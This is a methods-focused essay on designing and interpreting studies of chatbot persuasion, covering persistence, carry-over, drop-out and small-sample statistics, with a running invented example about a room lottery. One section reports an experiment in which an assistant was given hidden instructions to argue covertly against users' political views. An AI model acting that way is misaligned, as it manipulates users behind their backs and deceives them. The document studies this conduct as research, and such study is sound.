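Half of the 8-point effect disappears when students answer on the plain form. Two of the four lost points depend on the chatbot receiving the answer, which suggests compliance. The other two depend on students being reminded of the chatbot, which fits Kelman's identification. The chatbot's name might also remind students of its argument, so the second interpretation is less certain.

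Detecting such differences takes many people. If ratings have an SD of 20, the drop from 8 to 4 points is 0.2 SD. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,100 students across the four groups involved if the researcher compares only final answers, or about 1,600 if she adjusts for first answers and the retest correlation is 0.7. A small study should skip this step and give everyone the plain form.

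Restating the view makes it harder to agree without having understood. A student can tick the chatbot's definition after barely reading it, but she can't write it out from memory a few minutes later unless something stuck. The words she uses may also show where her restatement came from:

borrowed wording = share of her new words found in her own chatbot's messages − share found in another student's chatbot's messages

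A student's new words are those that appear in neither her first definition nor anything she wrote before the chatbot used them. Without the second condition, the measure would count words that the chatbot had repeated from her. Suppose she uses 20 new words, of which 9 appear in her own chatbot's messages and 6 in another student's. The difference is 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 30% allows for words that turn up in any conversation about fairness, such as "equal" and "deserve". A single pair of transcripts gives a noisy figure, so it is better to average over several other students from the same group.

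If the chatbot makes nearly the same argument to everyone, the result will be close to zero even for a student who copied every phrase. In that case, the researcher should check whether students who discussed the lottery use more of the chatbot's words than students who discussed campus food. Even a high result doesn't show that a student accepted the idea. Restating the chatbot's idea in different words is better evidence that she thought it through.

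### Whether arguing less means being persuaded

A student who stops arguing with a chatbot may also be easier to persuade, so going along with it may be more than a source of error. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to talk everyone out of their first opinion.

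People who thought they were talking with an AI disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

Tomaino explains the AI's extra persuasion by suggesting that arguing strengthens the arguer's own view. Someone who writes "yes, but it's easier to get motivated in the morning" has to come up with another reason for what she already believes. Three further results fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when participants learned that it could be persuaded, and it also shrank when they had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI had no advantage when participants read a one-way message they couldn't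 answer, so people don't seem to have simply trusted AI more.

Politeness probably doesn't explain the difference, because people should be more polite to a person than to a program. Indifference is harder to rule out, because someone who sees no point in arguing with a machine may also not bother to defend her view in the answer she gives afterwards.

Other evidence suggests that AI conversations persuade through their content. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead over expert human persuaders to the amount of information it can provide quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If participants had only been going along with the AI, it is not obvious why message length would matter so much.

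A chatbot study could distinguish real persuasion from going along by asking a random half of the students to raise objections during the conversation. After the final private rating, everyone would list any objections they had thought of but not sent. The two explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Arguing less made her easier to persuade | She went along without agreeing |
|---|---|---|
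| Private rating | Moves towards the chatbot | Stays near her first answer |
| Objections she thought of but didn't send | Few | Many |
| Effect of being asked to object | Her private rating moves less | Her messages change, but her private rating hardly does |

The last row is the most useful because it rests on random assignment. Suppose private ratings rise by 10 points among students who chat as they like and by 6 among those asked to object. If students were only going along, their private ratings would have changed little, leaving little for objections to reduce. The 4-point difference therefore suggests that not arguing made the students who chatted as they liked easier to persuade.

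The request to object could also change what the chatbot says. If the chatbot concedes points whenever a student objects, those students hear a weaker case, and their ratings may rise less for that reason alone. The chatbot should therefore present the same main arguments to both halves, and the researcher should check the transcripts to confirm that it did.

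## Testing whether the change lasts and appears outside the task

A private rating on a plain form still comes only minutes after the conversation, while the chatbot's argument is fresh in the student's mind. To claim that her view of the room lottery has changed for longer than an afternoon, the researcher has to ask again later. This tests persistence, or how much of an immediate effect remains at a later measurement. To claim that she thinks differently about fairness in general, the researcher also has to ask about something the chatbot never mentioned. This tests carry-over, or whether the change appears in new cases or tasks.

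### The retained share

Researchers can summarise persistence in one number:

retained share = later effect ÷ first effect

Both effects are differences from the comparison group, so in the earlier room lottery example the first effect is 10 − 3 = 7 points. Suppose that a month later the conversation group is 6 points above where it started and the comparison group is 4 points above. The later effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points, and the retained share is 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%. Looking only at the conversation group would give 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.

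The best-known result on persistence is from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After people talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief in it fell by about a fifth, and the drop was just as large two months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an effect on 400 people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong, which persisted for two weeks.

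Effects on political opinions seem to fade more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and recontacted participants from the first after a month. For the later comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Retained share |
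|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 102% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | 120% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issues, several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
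| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political issues, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

These shares are less precise than they look. In the humility study, the 95% confidence interval for the later effect runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 times the first effect, so "no detectable decay" is compatible with the effect having shrunk by about half.

In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so AI could have retained anywhere from 3% to 26% of its effect. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the share they retained could be anywhere from below zero to 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages leave people less chance to argue back, and views adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last. They saw no sign of this, but the ranges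 are so wide that they could easily have missed it.

Smaller effects at follow-up also take far more people to detect. The number needed is proportional to 1 ÷ (retained share)², so if researchers expect 40% of the effect to remain, they need about six times as many people at follow-up as on the day of the conversation, and about 50 times as many if they expect 14% to remain.

### When to ask again

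A single follow-up can't show whether an effect has settled or is still shrinking. In one experiment, 40% of the effect was left after one month. If it kept losing the same proportion every month, 16% would be left after two months and about 0.01% after ten. But when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people in a different experiment, mostly after about ten months, 14% of AI's effect remained. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly.

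A pilot study in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows the fading in more detail. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 4,423 Americans to one of two versions of a chatbot. When social media came up, one version argued that it is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, asked five questions about their attitudes while the chatbot's instructions were still active, and then repeated the questions six times.

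| Time since the first measurement | Effect in SD units | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | |
| 3 weeks | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 weeks | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 weeks | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 weeks | 0.060 | 35% |
| About 9 weeks | 0.027 | 16% |

The small rises and falls are probably chance, since each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. But a researcher who asked only at seven weeks would have reported that half the effect survived, and one who asked only at nine weeks would have reported that a sixth did.

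Asking the same people many times gives them more numbers to remember and stick to. It may be better to assign students at random to different follow-up dates, with half answering after two weeks and half after three months. Each date then has only half the sample, so this design suits a large study better than a small one.

### Who comes back

Drop-out can make a fading effect look permanent, or a permanent effect look as if it has grown. Suppose the chatbot raises the ratings of 50 students by 14 points and has no effect on another 50, so the average effect is 7 points. A month later, all the ratings are the same as they were just after the conversation. All 50 students who were persuaded answer the follow-up, but only 30 of the others do. The average effect among those who answer is 50 × 14 ÷ 80 = 8.75 points, so the retained share appears to be 125%.

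Calculating the first effect from the same 80 students corrects the share, because their first effect was also 8.75. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method for the 2,782 people who returned, out of 4,055. The method doesn't make the people who return typical of everyone else, and it doesn't help if the people whose opinions have slipped back are the ones who stay away.

The researcher should also compare return rates between groups. In the main experiment that followed the social media pilot, Velez and colleagues got answers from 81% of each group after eight weeks. They also checked whether the same kinds of people had answered in each group, because two groups can lose the same number of people but different kinds of people.

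If the rates differ, the researcher can calculate how much drop-out could affect the result. Suppose 80 of 100 students return in the conversation group and 70 of 100 in the comparison group. The conversation group has ten extra people, but the researcher can't tell who they are. Leaving out the ten whose ratings rose most gives a low estimate of the effect, and leaving out the ten whose ratings rose least gives a high one. These limits, known as Lee bounds, assume that anyone who would return after chatting about campus food would also return after discussing the lottery. If even the low estimate is above zero, drop-out is unlikely to explain the result.

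### What persistence and fading can prove

A lasting effect is evidence against momentary politeness as the explanation. A student who rated the lottery higher because she didn't want to contradict the chatbot no longer has that reason a month after the chat.

But if she remembers saying 60 after the conversation, she may say 60 again to be consistent, whatever her reason was the first time. The false answers that Strandberg and colleagues attributed to people still influenced their opinions a week later, so an answer can last without a persuasive argument behind it. A student who guessed what the researcher hoped to find may also remember that, and an email from the same researcher will remind her. Disguising the follow-up survey makes that reminder less likely, but it doesn't stop her from repeating her earlier answer to be consistent.

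To test whether students are just repeating a rating they remember, the researcher can have a random half of each group skip the rating right after the conversation. Suppose that a month later the effect is 4 points among students who gave that rating and 1 point among those who didn't. Most of the lasting effect would then depend on having put a number on the new view. If the effect is 4 points in both halves, the students were not simply repeating their earlier rating.

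Fading is at least as hard to interpret. If a part s of the first effect came from real changes of view and the rest from politeness, then:

retained share = s × share kept by real changes + (1 − s) × share kept by polite answers

Suppose the retained share is 20%. Every change may have been real, with a fifth of the effect surviving. Or only half of the effect may have been real, with 40% of that half surviving, while the other half came from people answering politely and vanished. We can't tell which happened from the follow-up alone. Real changes can fade because people forget arguments, hear better ones from their friends, or stop caring about the subject, so a later reversal doesn't show that the first answer was insincere.

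### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng and colleagues conclude that their chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted two weeks and grew stronger. Each participant rated eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. For four of them, the participant then spent five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change the rating. For the other four, the chat was about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

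The researchers expressed each change as a proportion of the first rating. Straight after the chats, the average change was 0.087 for the scenarios people had discussed and −0.020 for the others, a difference of 0.107. Two weeks later, the averages were 0.158 and 0.030, a difference of 0.128. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the retained share of 120%.

The index is flawed because it scores discussed and undiscussed scenarios differently. For discussed scenarios, a change in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, and that direction was always down for ratings above 5. For undiscussed scenarios, only a rise counts as positive. If a rating drifts from 8 to 7 for no reason, the index is +0.125 for a discussed scenario and −0.125 for an undiscussed one. Regression to the mean can therefore create a difference between the two kinds of scenario, and a larger one after two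 weeks than after five minutes.

A fairer check in the paper's supplement compares scenarios that people first rated on the same side of 5. It supports an immediate effect, since ratings changed for the discussed scenarios but not for the matching undiscussed ones. Over the next two weeks, ratings fell significantly for undiscussed scenarios that had started high, while ratings for discussed scenarios stayed at their level after the conversation. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two sets of ratings, and that difference narrowed, so on this comparison its influence partly faded. Teng and colleagues instead take these results as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

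Participants also rated the same eight scenarios each time, so some may have remembered their answers. They received a WhatsApp reminder about the follow-up, and the experimenter phoned those who were slow to reply. These problems make the claim of growing influence doubtful, but they don't show that the effect was false, and 47 of the 53 participants did return.

### New cases

The same data provide a rough test of whether the change carried over to scenarios the chatbot hadn't discussed. If the chatbot had changed people's core moral values, as the paper's title implies, their ratings of those scenarios should have changed too. Among the 47 people whom the chatbot urged to be more lenient about at least one scenario, the average rating for undiscussed scenarios went from 5.58 to 5.55 immediately after the chats. Some of these people also heard arguments for being stricter, which could have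 offset a shift toward leniency, and they had rated some of the undiscussed scenarios before hearing most of the arguments. Still, the chatbot seems more likely to have changed their verdicts on several scenarios than their underlying values.

Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, which the chatbot had no instructions to influence. The difference in these ratings between discussed and undiscussed scenarios was 0.099 on the same kind of index at first and 0.033 two weeks later, when it was no longer significant.

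Carry-over was weak in a different way in the social media pilot, where people apparently took in a claim about the evidence without applying it to a related policy. Those who talked with the favourable chatbot became less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, by 0.19 SD, and about 0.1 SD of that remained eight weeks later. But their support for banning social media for under-16s hardly changed at any point.

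A study of fairness should therefore measure old and new cases, both straight away and later. The table shows invented effects, in points out of 100, of a conversation about the room lottery:

| Case | Straight after | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for rooms (discussed) | 8 | 4 |
| Lottery for places on a popular course (new) | 6 | 3 |

Half of the effect lasts in both rows, and three quarters of it carries over from rooms to courses. If the second row were 0 and 0, the students would have changed only their verdict on rooms. If the second row were 6 and 0 and the first were still 8 and 4, they would have applied the argument beyond rooms at first, but later kept only their verdict on rooms or the memory of a number.

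For a random half of the students, the researcher should swap the two lotteries, so that the chatbot discusses course places and the new case is about rooms. Without the swap, a weak effect on the new case might only mean that students have firmer views about courses than about rooms. At least one new case should also take a different form, such as writing advice to a flatmate about splitting the rent, because students can recognise another lottery question as the same exercise.

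### Value priorities one task later

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot would affect a later task done without one. They told 200 US adults that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers their current city.

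The groups differed only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots were told to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The fourth group read a fixed AI text that restated the considerations in the dilemma, and could not reply to it. In the third round, nobody used AI.

Rahman and colleagues needed to measure people's values three times without asking the same questions twice. The full questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers split it into three parallel forms, each with one description for each of 19 values. When they tested all three on 100 other people, scores on each form had correlations of at least 0.88 with scores on the full questionnaire. Average scores still differed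 between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effects the researchers later found, so they varied the order of the forms and adjusted for the differences.

The main outcome was how far people put personal interests ahead of social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) ÷ 2

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence is concern for others. The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about each value. Compared with the reading group, personal focus rose by these amounts straight after the chat and the advice:

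| Chatbot | Rise in points | Rise in SD units |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

One task later, the differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was significant. The largest was only 27% of the smallest initial effect.

About a third of that convergence came from the reading group, where personal focus rose by 0.11 points between the second and third rounds. Over the same period, it fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chat groups. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a remaining effect of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

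In the first result, people's concern for others hardly fell. Their raw ratings of it dropped by only 0.01 to 0.20 points, and the shift came mainly from self-enhancement, which rose by more than half a point compared with the reading group. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating across all the questions, because someone who answers 5 to everything has no priorities among her values. With this adjustment, a higher rating for one value lowers the scores for the others. Suppose a woman rates concern for others at 5.0 both times, but her overall average rises from 4.0 to 4.2 because she rates achievement higher. Her adjusted score for concern for others falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

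The chat groups also typically spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second round. The extra time, the effort of writing messages or the chatbots' replies could each have caused the shift. A control group that spent the same extra time writing notes about the dilemma would help separate these possible causes.

The advice people wrote straight after the chat shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its content words with what their chatbot had written than with what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma. This is evidence that people took something from the chat, but Rahman and colleagues measured it only in the second round, so it doesn't show that they kept it for the next task. The overlap also didn't explain whose values shifted.

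By the third round, time had passed and people had just thought about a different dilemma, so the effect may have faded or the new dilemma may have brought other values to mind. Giving some people the questionnaire after an equally long break without a new dilemma would show which. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about studies that ask about values as soon as the chat ends. Changes in values can last longer than this. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effect was detectable four weeks later, but it was designed to strengthen concern for others, whereas these chatbots were instructed not to target a value.

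### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, people had a conversation because a researcher gave them one. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, persuasion had to fit into ordinary use. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built assistant. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups for eight weeks:

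- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

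The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: about 0 to 0.069), while the open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41).

One reason for the gap is that many people never encountered the covert arguments. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and a list of suggested topics, to create more chances for the subject to come up. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention.

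A mention is not always an argument, however. Among those who answered the final survey, the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side at least once was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group than in the others. If the instructions could influence people only through such conversations, then:

effect on those who heard the argument = effect of being in the covert group ÷ difference in the share who heard it

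This gives 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.068 SD when calculated from the unrounded figures. The effect on those who heard the argument was still less than a fifth of 0.36 SD, so exposure explains only a small part of the gap.

The rest could come from several differences between the two treatments. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The covert arguments were also asides, which someone planning a budget could skim past, whereas people in the open chat had no other task. More asides didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier use had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes didn't change any more than the others' did.

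Timing probably mattered too. Among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up within 24 hours before the final survey, the covert group's attitudes differed by 0.099 SD, compared with 0.059 SD when the window was seven days. This is consistent with an effect that fades within days, but people who happened to discuss money just before the survey may have differed from the rest in other ways.

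A demand effect could also explain part of the gap between the open and covert results, because only the open chat was plainly trying to persuade people. The social media pilot gives a hint of how much this matters, because its instructions were hidden but people were paid to discuss the subject. The effect was 0.17 SD, well above the covert result and well below the open one. This suggests that attention explains a good part of the gap, though the pilot covered another topic and compared a one-sided chatbot with a balanced one.

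Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but cancelled the follow-up when they found that the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted. The 0.36 SD effect was measured minutes after the conversation. If it faded as the effects of AI political persuasion did in the two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be around 0.14 SD after a month and 0.05 SD after ten months.

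## What a small study of university students can show

The invented study of 24 students is far too small to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, or most of the effects that large chatbot experiments have found, even those measured minutes after the conversation. A study of students also can't show whether people outside the university would react in the same way.

### The arithmetic of 16 out of 24

Sixteen of the 24 students (67%) preferred the revision. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 84%. The share of such students who prefer the revision could therefore plausibly be anywhere from slightly under half to five out of six.

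If students chose at random, a split of 16 to 8 or wider, in either direction, would occur in about 15% of studies (p = 0.15). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%, which would require at least 18 of the 24 students to make the same choice. If two thirds of all students really would choose the revision, only 26% of studies with 24 students would reach 18. A study would need about 70 students to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

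These figures compare the revision with an even split, which is often the wrong baseline. Adding a comparison group gives a better baseline but leaves only 12 students in each group. If 8 of 12 choose the revision after discussing it and 6 of 12 choose it without a discussion, the difference is 17 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −22 to 56.

Ratings are little better. Two groups of 12 have 80% power only for an effect of about 1.2 SD or larger, which is 24 points on a scale where answers have an SD of 20. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD. Two groups of 12 would detect an effect of that size about 13% of the time. Asking participants both before and after the conversation would lower the detectable effect to about 0.9 SD if the two answers correlate at 0.7, but that is still more than twice 0.36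 SD.

### Exaggerated and reversed effects

A small study that does find a significant effect will usually overstate it. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend working out two quantities:

exaggeration ratio = average size of the significant estimates ÷ true effect

wrong-sign rate = share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction

They call the two problems Type M errors (for magnitude) and Type S errors (for sign).

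Suppose a conversation really raises ratings of the room lottery by 4 points on a scale with an SD of 20, which is an effect of 0.2 SD. With 12 students in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

20 × √(2 ÷ 12) = 8.2 points

A difference is significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 8.2 = 16 points. The true effect is 4 points, so any study that finds a significant rise must overstate the effect at least fourfold.

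If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 78 would get a significant result. Of these, 71 would report that the chatbot raised ratings and 7 that it lowered them, so the wrong-sign rate is 9%. The significant estimates would average 19.5 points in size, which gives an exaggeration ratio of 4.9. The table repeats the calculation for larger groups. The calculation assumes the SD is known, which makes the smallest studies look slightly better than they are.

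| People in each group | Smallest effect detected with 80% power | Chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.2 SD | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong-sign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 SD | 8% | 4.9 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.8 SD | 11% | 3.4 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.6 SD | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.4 SD | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 392 | 0.2 SD | 80% | 1.1 | Almost 0 |

The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. The estimates of all 1,000 teams would average 4 points, which is correct. So a team that commits in advance to publishing its estimate, whatever it is, adds useful evidence even with 24 students, because someone else can later combine it with estimates from other studies.

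The calculation also depends on a guess about the true effect. If the conversation really moved ratings by 1 SD, a study with two groups of 12 would exaggerate the effect by a factor of only 1.2. The guess should therefore come from larger studies, not from the small study's own result.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, admitted that he would not typically use Type S and M error calculations himself, because he doesn't want to summarise evidence by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman's article with Carlin recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. They disagree about how to report results, but a reader who sees a 20-point effect from 24 students still has good reason to expect a smaller one in a repeat of the study.

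### When nothing changes significantly

Suppose instead that the group that discussed the lottery ends up 2 points above the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to 19 points. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the conversation had no effect, because the interval includes effects larger than almost any in the chatbot literature.

To claim that nothing important changed, she has to decide how large a change would be important and then rule out changes of that size. If she cares about changes of 5 points or more, the whole interval must lie between −5 and 5. Even if the true effect is zero, she needs about 670 students to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

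The same mistake is easy to make when a small study tests for compliance by having the designer stay in the room for only half of the students. If the designer's presence adds 0.2 SD, a comparison of two groups of 12 has only an 8% chance of finding a significant difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that nobody was being polite.

### A month of chats with 20 people

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied whether people think an AI can understand their values. They recruited 20 people through personal and professional networks. The participants were aged 20 to 29, with an average age of just under 23, and many were students. Together they described 15 cultural identities, and they lived in North America, Europe and Asia. Each received about $84 for at least four hours.

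The study went as follows:

1. For about a month, participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions told it to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. On average, people sent 159 messages.
2. They filled in the 57-question values questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues later shortened for their own experiment.
3. In interviews lasting about two hours in total, they explored a map of the topics in their chats and rated answers that an AI had written on their behalf.
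4. They compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from their own questionnaire. For the other, an AI had filled in the questionnaire on the basis of their chats.
5. They then read the AI's reasoning for each of its 57 answers.

Before and after the study, the students also said whether they agreed that AI systems can understand human values, and whether they agreed that AI systems can have them.

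Fifteen people thought the chart from their own questionnaire represented them better, and five preferred the AI's chart. At the end, 13 agreed that AI can understand human values, and seven agreed that it can have them.

The blind choice is weak evidence that people recognise their own answers. If everyone had guessed, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the AI's chart runs from 9% to 49%, so we can't tell from this study whether that preference is unusual or common.

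The ratings in step 3 are more informative because each person judged four kinds of answer without knowing how the AI had produced them. The questions included some that participants had written themselves, such as what they would ask a possible new friend. On these, the average ratings from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) were:

| What the AI used | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
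| The person's questionnaire | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 2.27 |

A generous rater would raise all four figures, so differences in generosity largely cancel out. The chat-based answers beat the random ones by more than a point, which is large enough to take seriously even with 20 people. Their lead over the questionnaire-based answers is too small to interpret. Some people gave the random answers middling ratings because they were pleasant and general enough to fit almost anyone, so a rating of 4.83 means less than it would if random answers had scored 1.

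The AI's questionnaire answers were within one point of the person's own 64% of the time, but two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time. Yun and colleagues treat such figures as descriptive benchmarks and don't draw statistical conclusions from them.

The belief that AI can understand values has no such baseline, because every participant went through the whole study. People may have been impressed by how well the AI described them, become fond of Day, or wanted to encourage researchers they knew. A comparison group could have chatted for the same month and had the same interview, but with maps and charts from a stranger's chats. If just as many of them had ended up convinced, the accuracy of the AI's descriptions would explain little of the belief.

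The thirteen were also counted by their opinions at the end, so they include anyone who already held that opinion at the start. Yun and colleagues found the largest change on a different question, where agreement that chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings rose by 0.51 SD. With 20 people, an effect of that size has an interval of very roughly 0 to 1 SD. Picking the largest of several changes also favours those inflated by chance, as picking significant results does.

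These questions are all about beliefs about AI. The study does not show whether participants' own values changed, because it compares each person's questionnaire with the AI's version instead of with one the same person completed later.

The explanations in step 5 changed how some people saw their answers. One man had given 5 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable. The AI gave 2, reasoning that he never talked about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. Others realised that they had misread a question. Either kind of revision could look like a change of values if the researcher repeated the questionnaire the next day.

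### Sample size and where the sample comes from

Critics of studies like these often object that the sample is "just 20 students". This objection combines two problems, that the sample is small and that students may differ from the people the claim is about. Recruiting more students reduces chance error but doesn't remove that difference.

Suppose a conversation raises ratings by 8 points among students at one university but by only 3 points among adults in general. A study of 2,400 students would estimate the effect at about 8 points, give or take 1.6. That estimate would be precise for students but about 5 points too high for adults in general. Studies of 24 randomly chosen adults would average the correct 3 points, but any single study would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

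Small samples can also hold less information than their size suggests. Snowball recruitment, in which participants bring in people they know, tends to produce groups of friends with similar opinions. The usual correction is:

effective sample = people ÷ (1 + (friends per group − 1) × correlation between friends' answers)

If the 24 students came as six groups of four friends, and friends' answers had a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size would be 24 ÷ 1.6 = 15, and the interval around 67% would be even wider.

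### The argument over student samples

The best-known criticism of student samples is a 1986 article by the psychologist David Sears, who called students a "narrow data base". He argued that students have less settled attitudes than older adults and are easier to persuade. If he is right, a chatbot study with students will tend to overestimate how easily chatbots change minds.

A second criticism came in 2010, when Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan popularised the term WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), they showed that 96% of participants in psychology research came from populations that make up 12% of humanity. Americans in particular are often outliers on psychological measures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that over 90% of experimental participants still come from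 the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries.

Druckman and Kam (2009) offer the main defence of student samples in *Students as Experimental Participants*. They point out that an experiment measures the difference a treatment makes, so students can be unusual without biasing the result. Bias arises only if the effect depends on a trait that students have more or less of than other people, and the researcher doesn't account for this.

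They illustrate this with simulated studies of a persuasive message. In the first set, the message moves everyone by 4 points, and samples of students, the general public and political activists all give the right answer on average. In the second set, the effect depends on how settled a person's attitude is, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

effect = 5 − 5 × how settled the attitude is

Each simulated sample has 200 people. In the student sample, 90% are at 0 and the rest are at 1. These proportions are reversed in the activist sample, and the general public sample centres on 0.5. The average effects are 4.5 points for students, 2.5 for the public and 0.5 for activists. A researcher who studied only students would report almost twice the message's effect on the public.

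But if she measures how settled each person's attitude is and includes it in her analysis, she recovers the formula on average from any of the three samples. Even the student sample contains 20 people with settled attitudes, which is enough to estimate how the effect changes with how settled an attitude is.

If 10% of students have settled preferences, a study of 24 students would include two or three of them. With one in each group, the estimated effect on people with settled preferences is the difference between two individuals, with a standard error of 28 points. The estimate would be right on average but too noisy to use. A small sample therefore makes it much harder to deal with the bias from using students, although the two problems are separate.

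She also has to know which trait matters. For a chatbot's argument about fairness, it could be how settled people's views are, how much they trust AI, or how used they are to being marked by someone who sets the right answer.

Druckman and Kam conclude that critics should have to name a relevant difference between students and other adults instead of dismissing student samples outright. They compared American college students with other adults in a 2006 survey and found no clear difference in party loyalty, ideology, social trust or several other political attitudes, though the two groups differed in political knowledge and in where they got their news. These results are reassuring about the traits in the survey but provide little evidence about persuasion by AI, where Sears has already named a plausible difference.

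They also argue that the setting of a study can matter more than who takes part. In an experiment they describe, political messages had smaller effects once participants could choose whether to hear them. The 15-minute chat in the invented study has this problem whoever takes part, since few people outside a study would choose to discuss their definition of "fair" with a chatbot.

### Who takes part in human-computer interaction research

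Many chatbot studies come from human-computer interaction, a field whose leading conference is CHI. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) reviewed all 465 papers from the 2014 conference. The most common sample size was 12 and the median was 18. In-person studies had a median of 15 participants, compared with 77 for remote ones. Among the studies that reported whether their participants were students, about a fifth used only students.

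Small samples can be reasonable for finding faults in a new interface. But Caine also calculated that a typical in-person experiment, in which 17 people each tried two versions of something, had only a 49% chance of detecting even a large effect.

She warned researchers not to treat such figures as a standard, because a common sample size is not necessarily an appropriate one. *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026) still justifies its 24 participants on the grounds that the number meets the field's standards for behavioural studies.

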